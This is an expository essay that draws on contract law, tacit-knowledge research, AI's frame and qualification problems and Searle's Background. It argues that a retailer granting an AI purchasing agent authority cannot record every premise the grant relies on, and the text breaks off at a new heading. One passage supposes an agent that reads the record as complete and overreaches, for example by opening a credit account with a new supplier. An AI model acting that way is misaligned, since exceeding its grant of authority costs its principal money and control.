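# Tacit and unarticulable premises: why a principal cannot record everything a grant of authority assumes

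## What does a grant of authority take for granted, and what is a record of it?

A grant of authority is permission to take a class of actions without asking each time. The agent is whoever acts under that authority, and the principal is the person or organization the agent acts for. A purchasing clerk is an agent, and so is an AI system that can place orders or send payments by itself through software tools. The principal relies on many facts staying the same but can write down only some of them.

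Take a retailer that lets an AI agent reorder stock, up to $20,000 an order, when less than two weeks' supply of a product remains. The manager who sets up this restocking grant writes down four things the retailer is counting on:

- the sales figures are right
- the supplier is trading normally
- prices are in their usual range
- the retailer still sells the product

Each of these is a premise, meaning something that must hold for the principal to want the grant used as written. The record is the list of premises that the principal writes when granting the authority. The four on the manager's list are worth recording. If a software fault counts every sale twice, for instance, three weeks' supply shows up as a week and a half, and the agent orders goods the shop doesn't need.

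The manager could have written down more premises, because the four written ones can all hold when the retailer would not want the order. A manufacturer might recall a kettle because it overheats while the retailer's catalogue still lists it, and the agent would buy more when stock fell. Another department might have set up a second agent to watch the same shelves. If both agents find ten days' supply left and each orders $18,000 worth, $36,000 of goods arrives, although each order was under the cap. Or the agent might order a truckload for delivery to a warehouse that the retailer plans to close for repairs next week.

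### Premises and limits

A record of premises is easily confused with a list of prohibitions, but it states facts the principal relies on rather than acts the principal forbids. Suppose a manager forbids an agent to spend more than $20,000 on one order, expecting a product to cost $4, and the supplier raises the price to $12. The agent can still spend $20,000 without breaching the limit, but the premise about prices has failed, and the money buys about 1,670 units instead of the 5,000 the manager expected.

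A principal could often express the same concern as a limit ("never order a product under recall") or as a premise ("no product in the range is under recall"). An agent breaks a limit by its own act, and the remedy is usually plain, whereas a premise can fail without anyone doing anything wrong. The damage from a failed premise may be confined to one product, as with a recall, or put every order in doubt, as with corrupted sales figures. The sensible response is therefore usually to stop and ask what the principal now wants.

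A premise also has to stay true. Open Casebook's *Reality and Illusion (Herein of the Doctrines of Mistake, Impossibility, and Frustration)*, a chapter for law students, points out that a contract for future performance rests on both assumptions about the present and predictions about the future. Lawyers traditionally treat errors about the present and failed predictions under separate doctrines, though the chapter suggests the difference may be smaller than it feels. For a standing grant, the difference nearly disappears, because a premise like "the sales figures are right" is both a statement about the day the manager wrote it and a prediction about every later order.

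### Relying on something without thinking of it

The manager could have assumed there would be no recall without ever thinking about one. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller called this kind of assumption tacit, and illustrated it with an absent-minded professor who steps out of the office into the corridor while reading a book. The professor assumes that the corridor floor is there without thinking about floors or considering whether this one might have been removed. The assumption still governs what the professor does, since a person who lacked it would look down first.

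Other contract scholars have used the idea. Wirtz (2012), in *Revolting Developments*, credits Allan Farnsworth with a very similar example, a person who steps into a room without checking for a floor. Eisenberg (2010), in *Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration*, says that people who share a tacit assumption treat some circumstance as certain, so the question of what to do if it doesn't hold never comes up. The counterpart in a grant of authority is a tacit premise, which the principal relies on without having it in mind.

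Most premises are probably like this. According to Open Casebook, the parties to a contract ever notice only an "infinitesimal fraction" of its assumptions, however cautious the lawyer who drafts it. Epstein and Eastes (2019), in *"Don't Have a Cow" . . . Or the Restatement (Second)*, make the milder claim that even the most comprehensive commercial agreement is unlikely to set out all the parties' factual assumptions. They expect agreements that the parties write themselves to omit many or most. Both claims are lawyers' generalizations and aren't based on counts, but they fit the restocking grant well enough. A manager who types four lines between meetings is like parties who write their own agreement.

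Wirtz is uneasy about tacit assumptions, at least as a basis for deciding who pays. If a possibility never occurred to anyone, what makes it true that anyone assumed it away? In the Arizona case of *Renner v. Kehl*, the buyers acquired leases on desert land to grow jojoba, which needs a lot of water, and then found that they could not feasibly drill to any. The trial judge found that the sellers, too, had assumed there was water. Wirtz replies that the sellers may just as well have thought the buyers were taking a big risk and wished them luck, and that nothing in the facts shows which they thought.

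This is a good objection to guessing at beliefs, but it has much less force on the buyers' side of the same case, because a jojoba farm needs water whatever anybody was thinking. The definition of a premise given above likewise depends on what must be true for the principal to want the grant used, whatever the principal had in mind. The agent doesn't have to share the premise, whereas contract law's "basic assumption" doctrine, as Dagan and Somech describe it in *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail* (2021), concerns beliefs that both parties take for granted.

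### Why premises go unrecorded

Collins (2001), a sociologist who studies how scientists pass on their skills, defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or verbal instructions. The distinction matters to someone who has to write a record, because they can only add knowledge of the second kind.

The recall is a case of "have not". Nobody asked the manager whether the restocking grant assumes that no product is under recall, so the assumption stayed tacit, but the manager would have answered "of course". In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins describes knowledge that is tacit "for no deep reason". One person may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other needs to hear. Collins calls the second "mismatched saliences", and thinks people can easily put this kind of knowledge into words.

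Other premises are unarticulable, meaning that the principal cannot state them in a form the agent could use, even when asked. For example, an experienced manager relies on demand looking like ordinary trade, and can tell from a glance at a week's sales that something is off. Asked what "off" looks like, the manager offers a rule, but sets it aside the next time it matters. Collins likewise distinguishes a kind of knowledge that nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee", a phrase meant to allow for future discovery.

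Unforeseen premises concern something the principal has never thought of. If nobody at the retailer has ever run two purchasing agents at once, the principal may never have considered that there could be a second one. Asking the principal would help here too, but somebody has to think of the question. The line between unforeseen and tacit premises is blurry. In *Mineral Park v. Howard*, a California case that Wirtz discusses, Howard agreed to dig earth and gravel from land in the Arroyo Seco ("dry gulch") and struck the water table, which raised the cost of extraction tenfold. Presumably neither side had expected this, yet both surely knew that there is water underground. It is unclear whether they tacitly assumed that the pit would be dry or never thought about water at all. A rough test is what the person says on hearing the question. "Of course" suggests a tacit premise and "that never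 occurred to me" an unforeseen one, though people don't always report their earlier assumptions accurately, particularly after losing money.

In the last case, an ordinary one, the principal notices a premise and decides that it isn't worth writing down. The manager knows about the warehouse repairs, expects to have revised the grant by then, and leaves them out. Something similar happened in Savage, Minnesota. The city persuaded owners of wetland property to accept a special tax assessment, which they expected to recover when developers bought the land. As Wirtz tells it, everyone knew that the Army Corps of Engineers might step in to protect the wetlands but thought it wouldn't, and the city engineer told one family of owners that it wouldn't. The Corps did step in, and stopped the project indefinitely.

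A principal is often right to leave out remote possibilities, because a record that included them all would never be finished. But a reader can't tell from the record which possibilities the principal left out deliberately and which the principal never thought of. For example, the record omits both the closure that the manager considered and dismissed and the second agent that the manager never imagined.

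### Any premise and every premise

An auditor could go through the omissions with the manager one at a time, asking whether the manager had assumed that there was no recall, that no other agent was ordering the same goods, and that the warehouse was open. The manager would say yes each time and write a new line. A longer meeting would still not have completed the record, though these answers can make it seem that it would.

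Even if we set unarticulable premises aside and grant that the manager could state any one of the rest, it does not follow that the manager could state them all in one record. Write S(p) for "the principal states premise p" and ◇ for "it is possible that". The claim about each premise taken singly is then ∀p ◇S(p), and the claim about all of them together is ◇∀p S(p). The first can be true while the second is false, just as a person can write down any given whole number but not all of them.

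Even a finite list of premises can be too long to record in practice. Suppose the restocking grant has 10,000 premises and each takes a minute to state. The manager could state any 240 of them in a four-hour meeting, but stating them all would take about four working weeks. The list may also grow as the manager works. Writing "no product is under recall" adds the premises that recall notices reach the agent promptly and that the product codes in the notices match the retailer's own. Open Casebook reports the same problem in contract drafting, where drafters miss a hundred contingencies for each one they address, and adding detail soon becomes self-defeating.

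Philosophers of tacit knowledge have run into the same ambiguity. Michael Polanyi, who made the subject famous, began from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* considers two readings of this claim. A person may be able to put parts of such knowledge into words, "just not all of it at the same time", or the parts themselves may be beyond words. Collins similarly says that people can make his easy kind of tacit knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time".

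Confusing the two claims leads to two errors. After something goes wrong, the missing premise is nearly always simple to state, so the manager who left it out looks careless. The manager may have been careless, but the ease of stating the premise afterwards is poor evidence of that, since thousands of others that never mattered would have been just as easy to state. Equally, a manager who forgot about recalls cannot excuse that particular gap by saying that no record is ever complete, even though this is true of the list as a whole. Which kinds of premise a principal can state, and how, is a separate question.

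### What a record is for

The list is bound to be incomplete, but it is still worth keeping, partly because the agent can't check premises that stay in the manager's head. With a list, the agent can check the sales figures against the till receipts before each order, look for notices about the supplier, compare today's price with last year's and confirm that the product is still in the catalogue. If a check fails, it can hold the order and ask.

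The other reason is that people can later see what the principal expected. Epstein and Eastes retell a case in which nobody could, *Sherwood v. Walker*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1887. The sellers agreed to sell a cow called Rose 2d of Aberlone for five and a half cents a pound, or less than $80. She was worth about that much if she was barren, but at least $750 if she was fertile. Before the buyer could collect her, the sellers learned that she was pregnant and refused to hand her over. The only direct evidence of what the two sides had believed was their own self-serving testimony. The majority inferred from the low price that both had thought she was barren. A dissenting judge concluded from the same facts that the buyer had thought she would breed, and the jury at the retrial found for the buyer. One line about their beliefs, written at the time of the sale, would have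 been better evidence, mainly because its author would not yet have known that she was pregnant.

A partial record may also do harm in two ways. The first is false reassurance. The manager sees the agent confirm four sensible premises before every order and stops worrying about the recall that no one wrote down. Without any list, the manager might have watched the orders more closely.

The second danger is that the agent may treat the record as complete and assume that anything left out does not matter. On this closed reading, an agent that comes across a recall notice confirms the four premises and buys the kettles. On an open reading, the record is partial and an omission does not show that something is irrelevant, so the agent still has to work out whether the retailer would want the order. A closed reading may also encourage overeager action, which serves the user's goal but goes beyond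 what the user authorized. For example, an agent that finds the usual supplier out of stock might open a credit account with a new one because nothing in the record rules it out.

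## Why can the conditions of an action not be listed in full?

Researchers in artificial intelligence found that they could not list an action's conditions in full long before anyone gave an AI agent a budget. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, wanted a program to hold its common-sense knowledge as sentences of formal logic and to decide what to do by deduction. If the designers of such a program left out a fact that everybody knows, the program didn't have it, so they had to try to write everything down.

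The frame problem is that describing what an action leaves unchanged takes an enormous number of sentences. The qualification problem is that one can never finish describing what has to be true for the action to succeed. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, still count both among the hard problems of reasoning about action, along with the ramification problem of working out an action's indirect effects.

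A record of premises is mostly a list of what has to be true, so it resembles the qualification problem more closely than the frame problem. Researchers have largely solved the frame problem, but their solution depends on an assumption that a retailer cannot make.

### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. Murray Shanahan explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem* with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, anybody would expect it to still be blue. The two rules don't imply this, because neither rules out that moving an object also changes its colour. The designer has to add "frame axioms" stating that an object keeps its colour when moved and its position when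 painted.

Stating everything that each action leaves unchanged takes many sentences, called frame axioms. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at about 2 · A · F frame axioms for A actions and F facts. Each pairing of an action with a fact needs one axiom for when the fact is true and stays true, and one for when it is false and stays false. A purchasing system with 20 actions, such as ordering a product, cancelling an order or paying an invoice, and 50 facts that can change could therefore need about 2,000 axioms (2 × 20 × 50). Nearly all of them would be as obvious as "paying an invoice does not close the warehouse".

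The logician Raymond Reiter found a much shorter way of writing them. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, called it a simple solution, and added "(sometimes)". The trick is to go through the facts instead of the actions, and to write down for each fact everything that can change it. The result is a successor-state axiom, which has this general form:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

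Here s is a situation and do(a, s) is the situation after action a. The formula γ⁺ collects all the ways an action can make F true, and γ⁻ all the ways an action can make it false. So F holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the fact that a product is on order, the axiom might be:

OnOrder(p, do(a, s)) ↔ a = order(p) ∨ (OnOrder(p, s) ∧ a ≠ cancel(p) ∧ a ≠ receive(p))

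Paying an invoice does not appear in this axiom. When the action is a payment, the right-hand side shrinks to OnOrder(p, s), so the product is on order afterwards exactly if it was on order before. The same goes for the other sixteen actions that the axiom leaves out, and nobody had to write a sentence about any of them. The system now needs one axiom for each fact and one for each action, to state when the action is possible. That is 50 + 20 = 70 instead of 2,000. (The count omits the statements that "order" and "cancel" and so on name different actions, which a program can write out by itself.)

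The saving depends on what Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption, that γ⁺ and γ⁻ together cover every way the fact can change. If the designer forgets that a supplier can also cancel an order, the program will still conclude that the kettles are on their way. Every change in this formalism must also come from a named action, so a bankruptcy or a safety recall has no effect until someone names it. Soutchanski explains the "sometimes" by listing other limits. The method handles only actions that happen one at a time, take no time and have a single definite result, and the designer must work out their indirect effects in advance. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, adds that successor-state axioms solve only the problem of representation. The program must still infer, from one situation to the next, that each unchanged fact continues to hold.

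The frame problem therefore matters less for written records than its fame suggests. One sentence can replace hundreds that follow a pattern, so length alone doesn't make a list hopeless. For example, a manager can write "my other instructions stand until I change them" instead of repeating each one. But the short version is safe only if somebody knows everything that could make a difference, and a manager writing a record doesn't.

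Soutchanski acknowledges that Reiter's method also ignores all the "minor" qualifications and assumes that the designer has specified every precondition in the 20 axioms that state when each action is possible.

### What has to be true

McCarthy drew attention to those minor qualifications in 1977 and returned to them in 1980 in *Circumscription*. The later paper considers what it takes to cross a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, "and yet anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements".

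Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, quote the 1977 version, which requires that no "cow turd dropped by a passing hawk" land squarely on the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. They also credit McCarthy with what became the standard example, in which starting a car requires fuel in the tank, a connected battery, intact wiring and no potato in the tailpipe. A sensible driver does not check for potatoes. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, points out that even a driver who checked could not be sure, since somebody could block the pipe while the driver was walking round to the door. The premises of a standing grant can likewise become false after someone has checked them.

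Ginsberg and Smith separate three difficulties. The language may be unable to express some conditions, there may be too many conditions to write down, and even a complete list may be too long to check before every action. They set the first difficulty aside and work on the other two, which is reasonable for computer scientists, but a principal can't set it aside so easily. If the manager's record has terms only for stock, suppliers and prices, it may have no way to express the premise that no other agent is buying for the same shelves.

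Conditions also need exceptions. Ginsberg and Smith imagine toy blocks on a floor and a rule that nobody can move a block into an occupied place. With 100 blocks, each block has 99 occupied places it can't move into, so this one rule produces 9,900 particular obstacles. If a rod joins two blocks like a dumbbell, the left block can move into the right block's place, because the right block moves out of the way. The rule then needs an exception. If a third block stands just beyond the dumbbell, the right block can't move, and the exception needs an exception. A premise such as "no product is under recall" needs exceptions in much the same way. It is too strict if the recall covers only one batch, unless the supplier can't tell which batch is on the truck.

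They propose writing fewer, more general sentences. The designer states constraints on the world instead of attaching conditions to each action. The program then predicts an action's result and treats the action as blocked if that result would break a constraint. A well-chosen general premise can cover some cases that its author never imagined. For example, a retailer could write "all stock must fit in a warehouse that is open". That would stop a truckload bound for a building under repair, and it might also stop a second agent's duplicate order if space is short, although nobody had thought about second agents.

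A program can infer some of an action's conditions from constraints on what can be true together, but not all of them. For example, an engine can't run while its exhaust is blocked, but the program can't determine from this constraint alone whether a potato in the exhaust stops the engine from starting or the engine blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith therefore have the designer mark which constraints can block each action, and somebody also has to think of the constraints.

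None of this proves that the list of conditions is infinite. McCarthy objected that a full statement would take an "impractical and implausible" number of qualifications. The conditions for a legal chess move fit on a page because the rules settle in advance what can matter. Outside games, the case for an endless list rests on experience, since whatever list one person writes, the next can add to it. That experience should still be convincing to a manager who has limited time to write the list.

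### Acting as if nothing is wrong

People still cross rivers and start cars. McCarthy uses a well-known puzzle to show how. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A would-be solver suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't mention but doesn't rule out. If you exclude bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When you give up and explain the solution, this "inventive dunce" objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

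One could rewrite the puzzle to rule out every other way across and every mishap with the boat. McCarthy thinks that would be cheating, because ordinary people don't need the extra sentences. They assume that there is no bridge and that the boat works, and they drop either assumption if they hear otherwise.

Standard logic can't do this. It is monotonic, which means that whatever follows from a set of sentences still follows after more sentences join the set. If "reorder the kettles" followed from low stock, it would still follow once the agent heard of a recall. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for guessing that the things which must have a certain property, given the known facts, are the only things that have it. Where A(P) is a sentence that contains the property P, circumscribing P means adding every sentence of this form:

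A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

If any property Φ meets all the conditions that A places on P, and everything with Φ also has P, then the formula lets us conclude that everything with P also has Φ. Φ and P therefore apply to exactly the same things.

McCarthy illustrates this with three toy blocks, and it works the same way for recalls. Let P mean "is under recall", and suppose the agent knows only that the kettle and the toaster are under recall, so A(P) is P(kettle) ∧ P(toaster). Take Φ(x) to be "x is the kettle or x is the toaster". Both conditions on the left hold, and the agent may conclude that no other product is under recall. If it then learns that the blender is under recall too, this Φ no longer meets the conditions, and the agent can't use it to draw that conclusion.

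In the restocking grant, the property to keep as small as possible is abnormality. The manager's rule is "low stock and nothing abnormal, so reorder":

Low(p) ∧ ¬Ab(p) → Reorder(p)

The agent knows that the stock of kettles is low. In standard logic it could not apply the rule, because nobody has told it that the kettle is not abnormal. With circumscription, it compares the possible situations that fit what it knows and keeps only those with no unnecessary abnormality. (In the later version described by Thielscher, everything else may vary in this comparison.) Nothing the agent knows requires the kettle to be abnormal, so it assumes that the kettle is normal and reorders.

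Now suppose the manufacturer recalls the kettle. The recall makes a difference only if the agent has both the notice, Recalled(kettle), and a rule that recalled products are abnormal, Recalled(p) → Ab(p). If it has both, it follows that the kettle is abnormal, and the agent loses its reason to reorder. But it hasn't gained a reason to refuse, so the manager would need another rule to make it stop and ask.

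| Does the agent have the recall notice? | Does it have the rule that a recalled product is abnormal? | What it assumes about the kettle | Does the rule support the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal | Yes |
| No | Yes | Normal | Yes |
| Yes | No | Normal | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Abnormal | No |

The kettle is dangerous in every row, and in three of the four the agent has reason to buy more. If the agent lacks only the recall notice, better information would have prevented the mistake. More information about recalls would not have helped an agent that has the notice on file but was never told the rule that recalls affect reordering.

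McCarthy wrote that a conclusion reached by circumscription is correct only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account, and that to circumscribe is to conjecture that we have. Databases often rely on a cruder assumption of the same kind, the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not on file as false. In a puzzle like that of the missionaries and cannibals, the conjecture is safe because by convention nothing outside the text matters. But if six people really came to a riverbank with this problem, McCarthy says, one would treat the result as a hypothesis. A program might act on that hypothesis at once, or it might first look for facts that would prove it wrong. Default reasoning of this kind lets an agent act without a full list of conditions, but it does not produce the list.

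McCarthy argues that assigning probabilities to obstacles doesn't solve this problem, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they consider bridges or sea monsters at all, so they have no set of possibilities to spread the probabilities over. A manager could tell the agent to go ahead when the total chance of the obstacles is low, but that total would leave out any obstacle the manager had never imagined, such as a second purchasing agent. Setting aside five per cent for "something I haven't thought of" would be prudent and might justify a lower spending cap, but it wouldn't tell the agent what to look for.

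The manager might also try to complete the record with one more line, "and nothing else is wrong". McCarthy's method already includes something similar, since it treats "something wrong with the boat" as a thing one can reason about. Thielscher, too, thinks that general catch-alls are the only solution, since nobody can list every reason why an action might fail. McCarthy admits that saying a tool works unless something prevents it is, taken literally, close to saying that it works unless it doesn't, but he values the claim because it prompts a program to plan on using the tool. Such a line would complete the record but help the agent little, because the agent can check the sales figures against the till receipts but cannot check that nothing else is wrong.

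### Abnormality needs a cause

Circumscription also had a technical fault that appeared when one action made another impossible. The logician Vladimir Lifschitz noticed the fault in 1987, and Thielscher later set out to repair it.

Thielscher's example has a robot called Robbie, two blocks on a table and some glue. Since nothing suggests a problem, Robbie should be able to move block A onto block B, or glue A to the table. If Robbie glues A down first, trying to move it should fail. In this sensible story, the only abnormality is that A cannot be moved after it is glued.

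In another story with only one abnormality, A is immovable at the start, for no reason. The gluing action needs a movable block, so it fails, A never sticks to the table, and afterwards A can move. No abnormality can be removed from either story, so circumscription keeps both, and it allows only conclusions that are true in every story it keeps. It also keeps two more stories, in which the gripper or the glue is faulty at the start. So the program can't conclude that Robbie can do anything, even move A before any glue comes out.

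An agent with purchasing authority could have the same problem. Suppose it plans to close a supplier's account and then place an order with that supplier. It should predict that the closure will succeed and the order will fail. But if it only minimizes abnormality, it can't rule out the possibility that the accounts system breaks down for no reason, the closure fails and the order goes through.

Thielscher argues that the method fails because it ignores causes. Gluing a block down explains why it won't move later, but nothing explains why a block would be stuck at the start. The Yale shooting problem, a famous counterexample to early solutions of the frame problem, shows the same flaw in those solutions. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a turkey. A program that assumes as few changes as possible can't rule out that the gun unloaded itself during the wait and the turkey lived.

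In the repair, abnormality becomes a fact that actions can cause and that then persists. By default, nothing is abnormal at the start and no abnormality arises later without a cause. Contrary evidence overrides either default, but neither default can rule out an abnormality that an earlier action has caused. Thielscher proves that with these rules the program reaches all three sensible conclusions about Robbie: moving works, gluing works, and moving fails after gluing. Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, also combined solutions to the two problems, but still used a form of circumscription.

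An agent acting under a grant of authority may therefore presume that the world is normal, but it shouldn't extend this presumption to the effects of its own actions. If its last three orders filled the warehouse, the lack of space is a predictable result of those orders. Still, the repair makes better use of the causes already listed without adding new ones. Thielscher's program treats a glued block as immovable only because Thielscher wrote a sentence saying that glue has this effect.

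Thielscher's theory also lets a robot draw conclusions from failure. If Robbie tries to move a clear block and can't, the program infers that either the block is stuck or the gripper is broken, and a designer who knows that the blocks are well made can set it to consider the gripper first. A catch-all is useful here because the robot can use it to work out roughly where to look for the cause.

An agent acting under a grant often gets no sign that a premise has failed. The qualification problem concerns the conditions for an action to succeed, while a premise is a condition for the principal to want the action. A car with a potato in its tailpipe doesn't start, so the driver knows something is wrong. But when an agent orders recalled kettles, the supplier accepts the order and the truck arrives, so the agent sees nothing to explain and may well place the same order again next month.

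### Knowing which facts matter

Even if the manager could finish the list, the agent would still have to work out which lines mattered to the order it was about to place. Many philosophers think this is the deeper problem. Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* introduces it with three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

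The robot's designers build R1D1, which works out the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. Their last model, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

A very long record would put an agent in R2D1's position. With 10,000 premises on file, the agent would have to check all of them before each order to find the few that mattered, because it could not dismiss a premise without first looking at it.

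Dennett also gives a reason to doubt that a shorter record could replace the long one. Making a sandwich at midnight depends on a great many facts that nobody notices knowing, for example that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, or that the hand holding the mayonnaise jar can't also spread with the knife. Dennett thinks we know trillions of such things. Vast numbers of them have no logical connection with each other, so one couldn't write down a few principles and deduce all the rest. This seems generally right, though Ginsberg and Smith's constraints show that some clusters of facts do follow from one sentence.

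The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the difficulty of knowing how much to reconsider "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it has to revise its belief about where the cup is, and also about the spoon if there was one in the cup, and it needs some way to tell when it has revised enough. Which facts are relevant depends on what it is doing. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is bare. An instruction to consider only what is relevant therefore doesn't tell the robot where to stop. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because the robot must pick out the relevant features to recognize its context, and it needs a wider context to do that. Fodor held that no one can draw a boundary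 in advance between the facts that might matter and those that can't. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, uses "frame problem" in this broad sense, for the difficulty of explaining how any "non-magical" system responds to what is relevant in its context.

Fodor also questioned the idea that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. As Shanahan notes, a program can represent this in one line, so it is not a problem for the logic. But "most things stay the same" is true only if we have already chosen sensible things to count. The premise "nothing has changed since I wrote this" has the same weakness, because something has always changed, even if it is only the date or a two-cent difference in the price of toasters. The manager means that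 nothing important has changed, and the agent needs to know what is important.

Shanahan judges the technical frame problem to be "more-or-less solved". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that 2,000 axioms prevent us from building a reasoning machine, but it doesn't answer Dennett and Fodor's broader question, which Shanahan treats separately. Dennett had already granted that McCarthy and Hayes meant something narrower by the term, and apologized for borrowing it for "the whole pudding".

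Other replies do address the wider problem. The AI researcher Drew McDermott described a "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to update only what the action is known to change and leave the rest alone. This takes little computation and usually works, but it misses the spoon. McDermott also observed that people often overlook consequences, as beginners do at chess, so a machine that sometimes stops thinking too soon may be no worse than we are. Fodor answers that this doesn't explain where to stop. Fast search doesn't remove the difficulty either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to recognize that bananas and mandolins are relevant.

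For practical purposes, McDermott seems to have the stronger argument. Purchasing clerks decide what is relevant every day, under instructions far shorter than 10,000 lines, and they mostly get it right. So some physical systems can judge relevance, and an agent that judged it as well as a good clerk would be good enough for the shop. Fodor's argument survives only in part, in that nobody has written down how the clerk does it as a set of sentences.

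Shanahan points out that much of the argument's force depends on assuming that thinking consists of inference over stored sentences, which many researchers reject. An AI system that works differently may escape the problem, and how well language models supply common sense has to be tested by experiment. But the record consists of sentences whichever agent reads it. The manager can add "check for recalls", but to apply even that line sensibly, the agent has to recognize that a notice headed "voluntary safety action", about a model number the retailer doesn't use, concerns the kettle it is about to buy.

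## Which premises can people rely on but not put into words?

A manager who adds "no product is under recall" to the record hasn't settled what counts as a recall. The line may or may not cover a recall notice issued in another country, or one the manufacturer withdrew last week. The manager can add a definition, but the agent has to interpret the definition too.

Some philosophers of language think every sentence relies on something unstated, so no record could state everything it relies on. Research on tacit knowledge raises a different difficulty, that people can do things they can't describe. The philosophers' argument applies to every line of a record, but it doesn't show that any particular premise can't be put into words. The research on tacit knowledge comes closer, though it identifies fewer such premises than people often suppose.

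### What an order leaves unsaid

In *Literal meaning*, the philosopher John Searle (1978) imagines ordering a hamburger and getting one inside a cubic yard of solid plastic, or one a mile wide. The restaurant would not have filled the order, although the customer said nothing about plastic or width. Searle later used an order of steak and fried potatoes instead. Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, quotes the list of things that customer takes for granted, such as that the waiter won't stuff the meal into the customer's pockets or take it to the customer's house.

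Searle called these "background assumptions", and he called everything of this kind that we rely on "the Background". They differ from assumptions that come from the meanings of words. "John has stopped smoking" implies that John used to smoke, because of what "stop" means, and "reorder the kettles" implies that the retailer has ordered kettles before. But nothing in the wording of that instruction implies that the kettles should work, or that they should come in boxes the shop can sell.

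Someone told to "cut the grass" who stabbed the lawn with a knife would not have obeyed, and neither would someone told to cut a cake who ran it over with a lawnmower. Searle attributes the difference to our knowledge of how people cut grass and cakes, not to two meanings of "cut". Recanati imagines a place where people slice grass into strips to sell to customers who want a lawn quickly. A worker there who mowed the grass would have disobeyed the same instruction.

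Two of Searle's claims matter for a written record: any utterance depends on an indefinite number of background assumptions, and nobody can state one of them without relying on more. Suppose the manager explains that a recall is a notice from the manufacturer telling shops to stop selling a product. The manager is assuming that the notice is genuine, still in force and about the version the retailer sells. The manager can write those assumptions down too, but "still in force" depends on some way of telling when a notice has lapsed, and "version" depends on some way of counting versions.

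For any record R, let B(R) be the set of assumptions that a reader needs to interpret R but that R doesn't state. Searle claims that B(R) is never empty. If the manager writes down an assumption b from B(R), the record becomes R ∪ {b}, and B(R ∪ {b}) isn't empty either. Recanati calls this local expressibility with global inexpressibility, meaning that people can state each assumption but not all of them at once.

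This is a stronger reason why someone who can state any one premise still can't state them all. The manager with 10,000 premises ran out of time, but if Searle is right, a manager with unlimited time wouldn't finish either. Searle and Recanati support the claim with examples rather than a proof. They show that one sentence after another depends on unstated assumptions, and invite the reader to find one that doesn't.

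### Is the full list in the manager's head?

Searle's own position makes it doubtful that the record is a poor copy of a complete version in the manager's mind. Before working on the Background, Searle defended a "Principle of Expressibility", that whatever a speaker can mean, the speaker can say, and he continued to defend it afterwards. Recanati reconciles the principle with the Background in a way that Searle probably intended. On this account, our thoughts depend on the Background as much as our sentences do, so a sentence can match a thought exactly because both leave the same things open.

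Recanati thinks this fails because a wish can't stay the same while what would satisfy it changes. The sentence "cut the grass" keeps its meaning whether the gardener ought to mow or to slice, but wanting the grass mowed and wanting it sliced are different wishes. On this view, the manager means something definite that the words don't fully specify, so "what did you mean by a recall?" has a right answer.

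An example from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) partly supports Recanati. Someone says, "Shew the children a game." The other person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice, and ruled them out, before giving the order. The speaker surely need not have, but the objection is still fair. The premise was tacit, but the speaker could state it as soon as it failed.

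But Wittgenstein also points out that nobody has fixed the boundary of what counts as a game. Board games, card games, ball games and patience resemble each other in overlapping ways, with no one feature common to them all. We could draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose. If somebody else drew one, however, Wittgenstein could not accept it as the boundary he had always had in mind, because he had never wanted one. So the parent who objects to dice is reporting what the order meant, but may have to decide on the spot whether it allowed a card game that children play for matchsticks.

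A manager answering questions about recalls is in the same position. A manager who says "Of course I didn't want you to buy kettles that catch fire" is stating a premise they already held, but one who says "No, a notice in another country doesn't count" may be deciding that on the spot. Both answers are worth writing down, though the manager could have recorded only the first when making the grant. Asking a principal about tacit premises therefore produces some new premises as well as existing ones, and the principal may not notice which are new.

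### Premises too basic to mention

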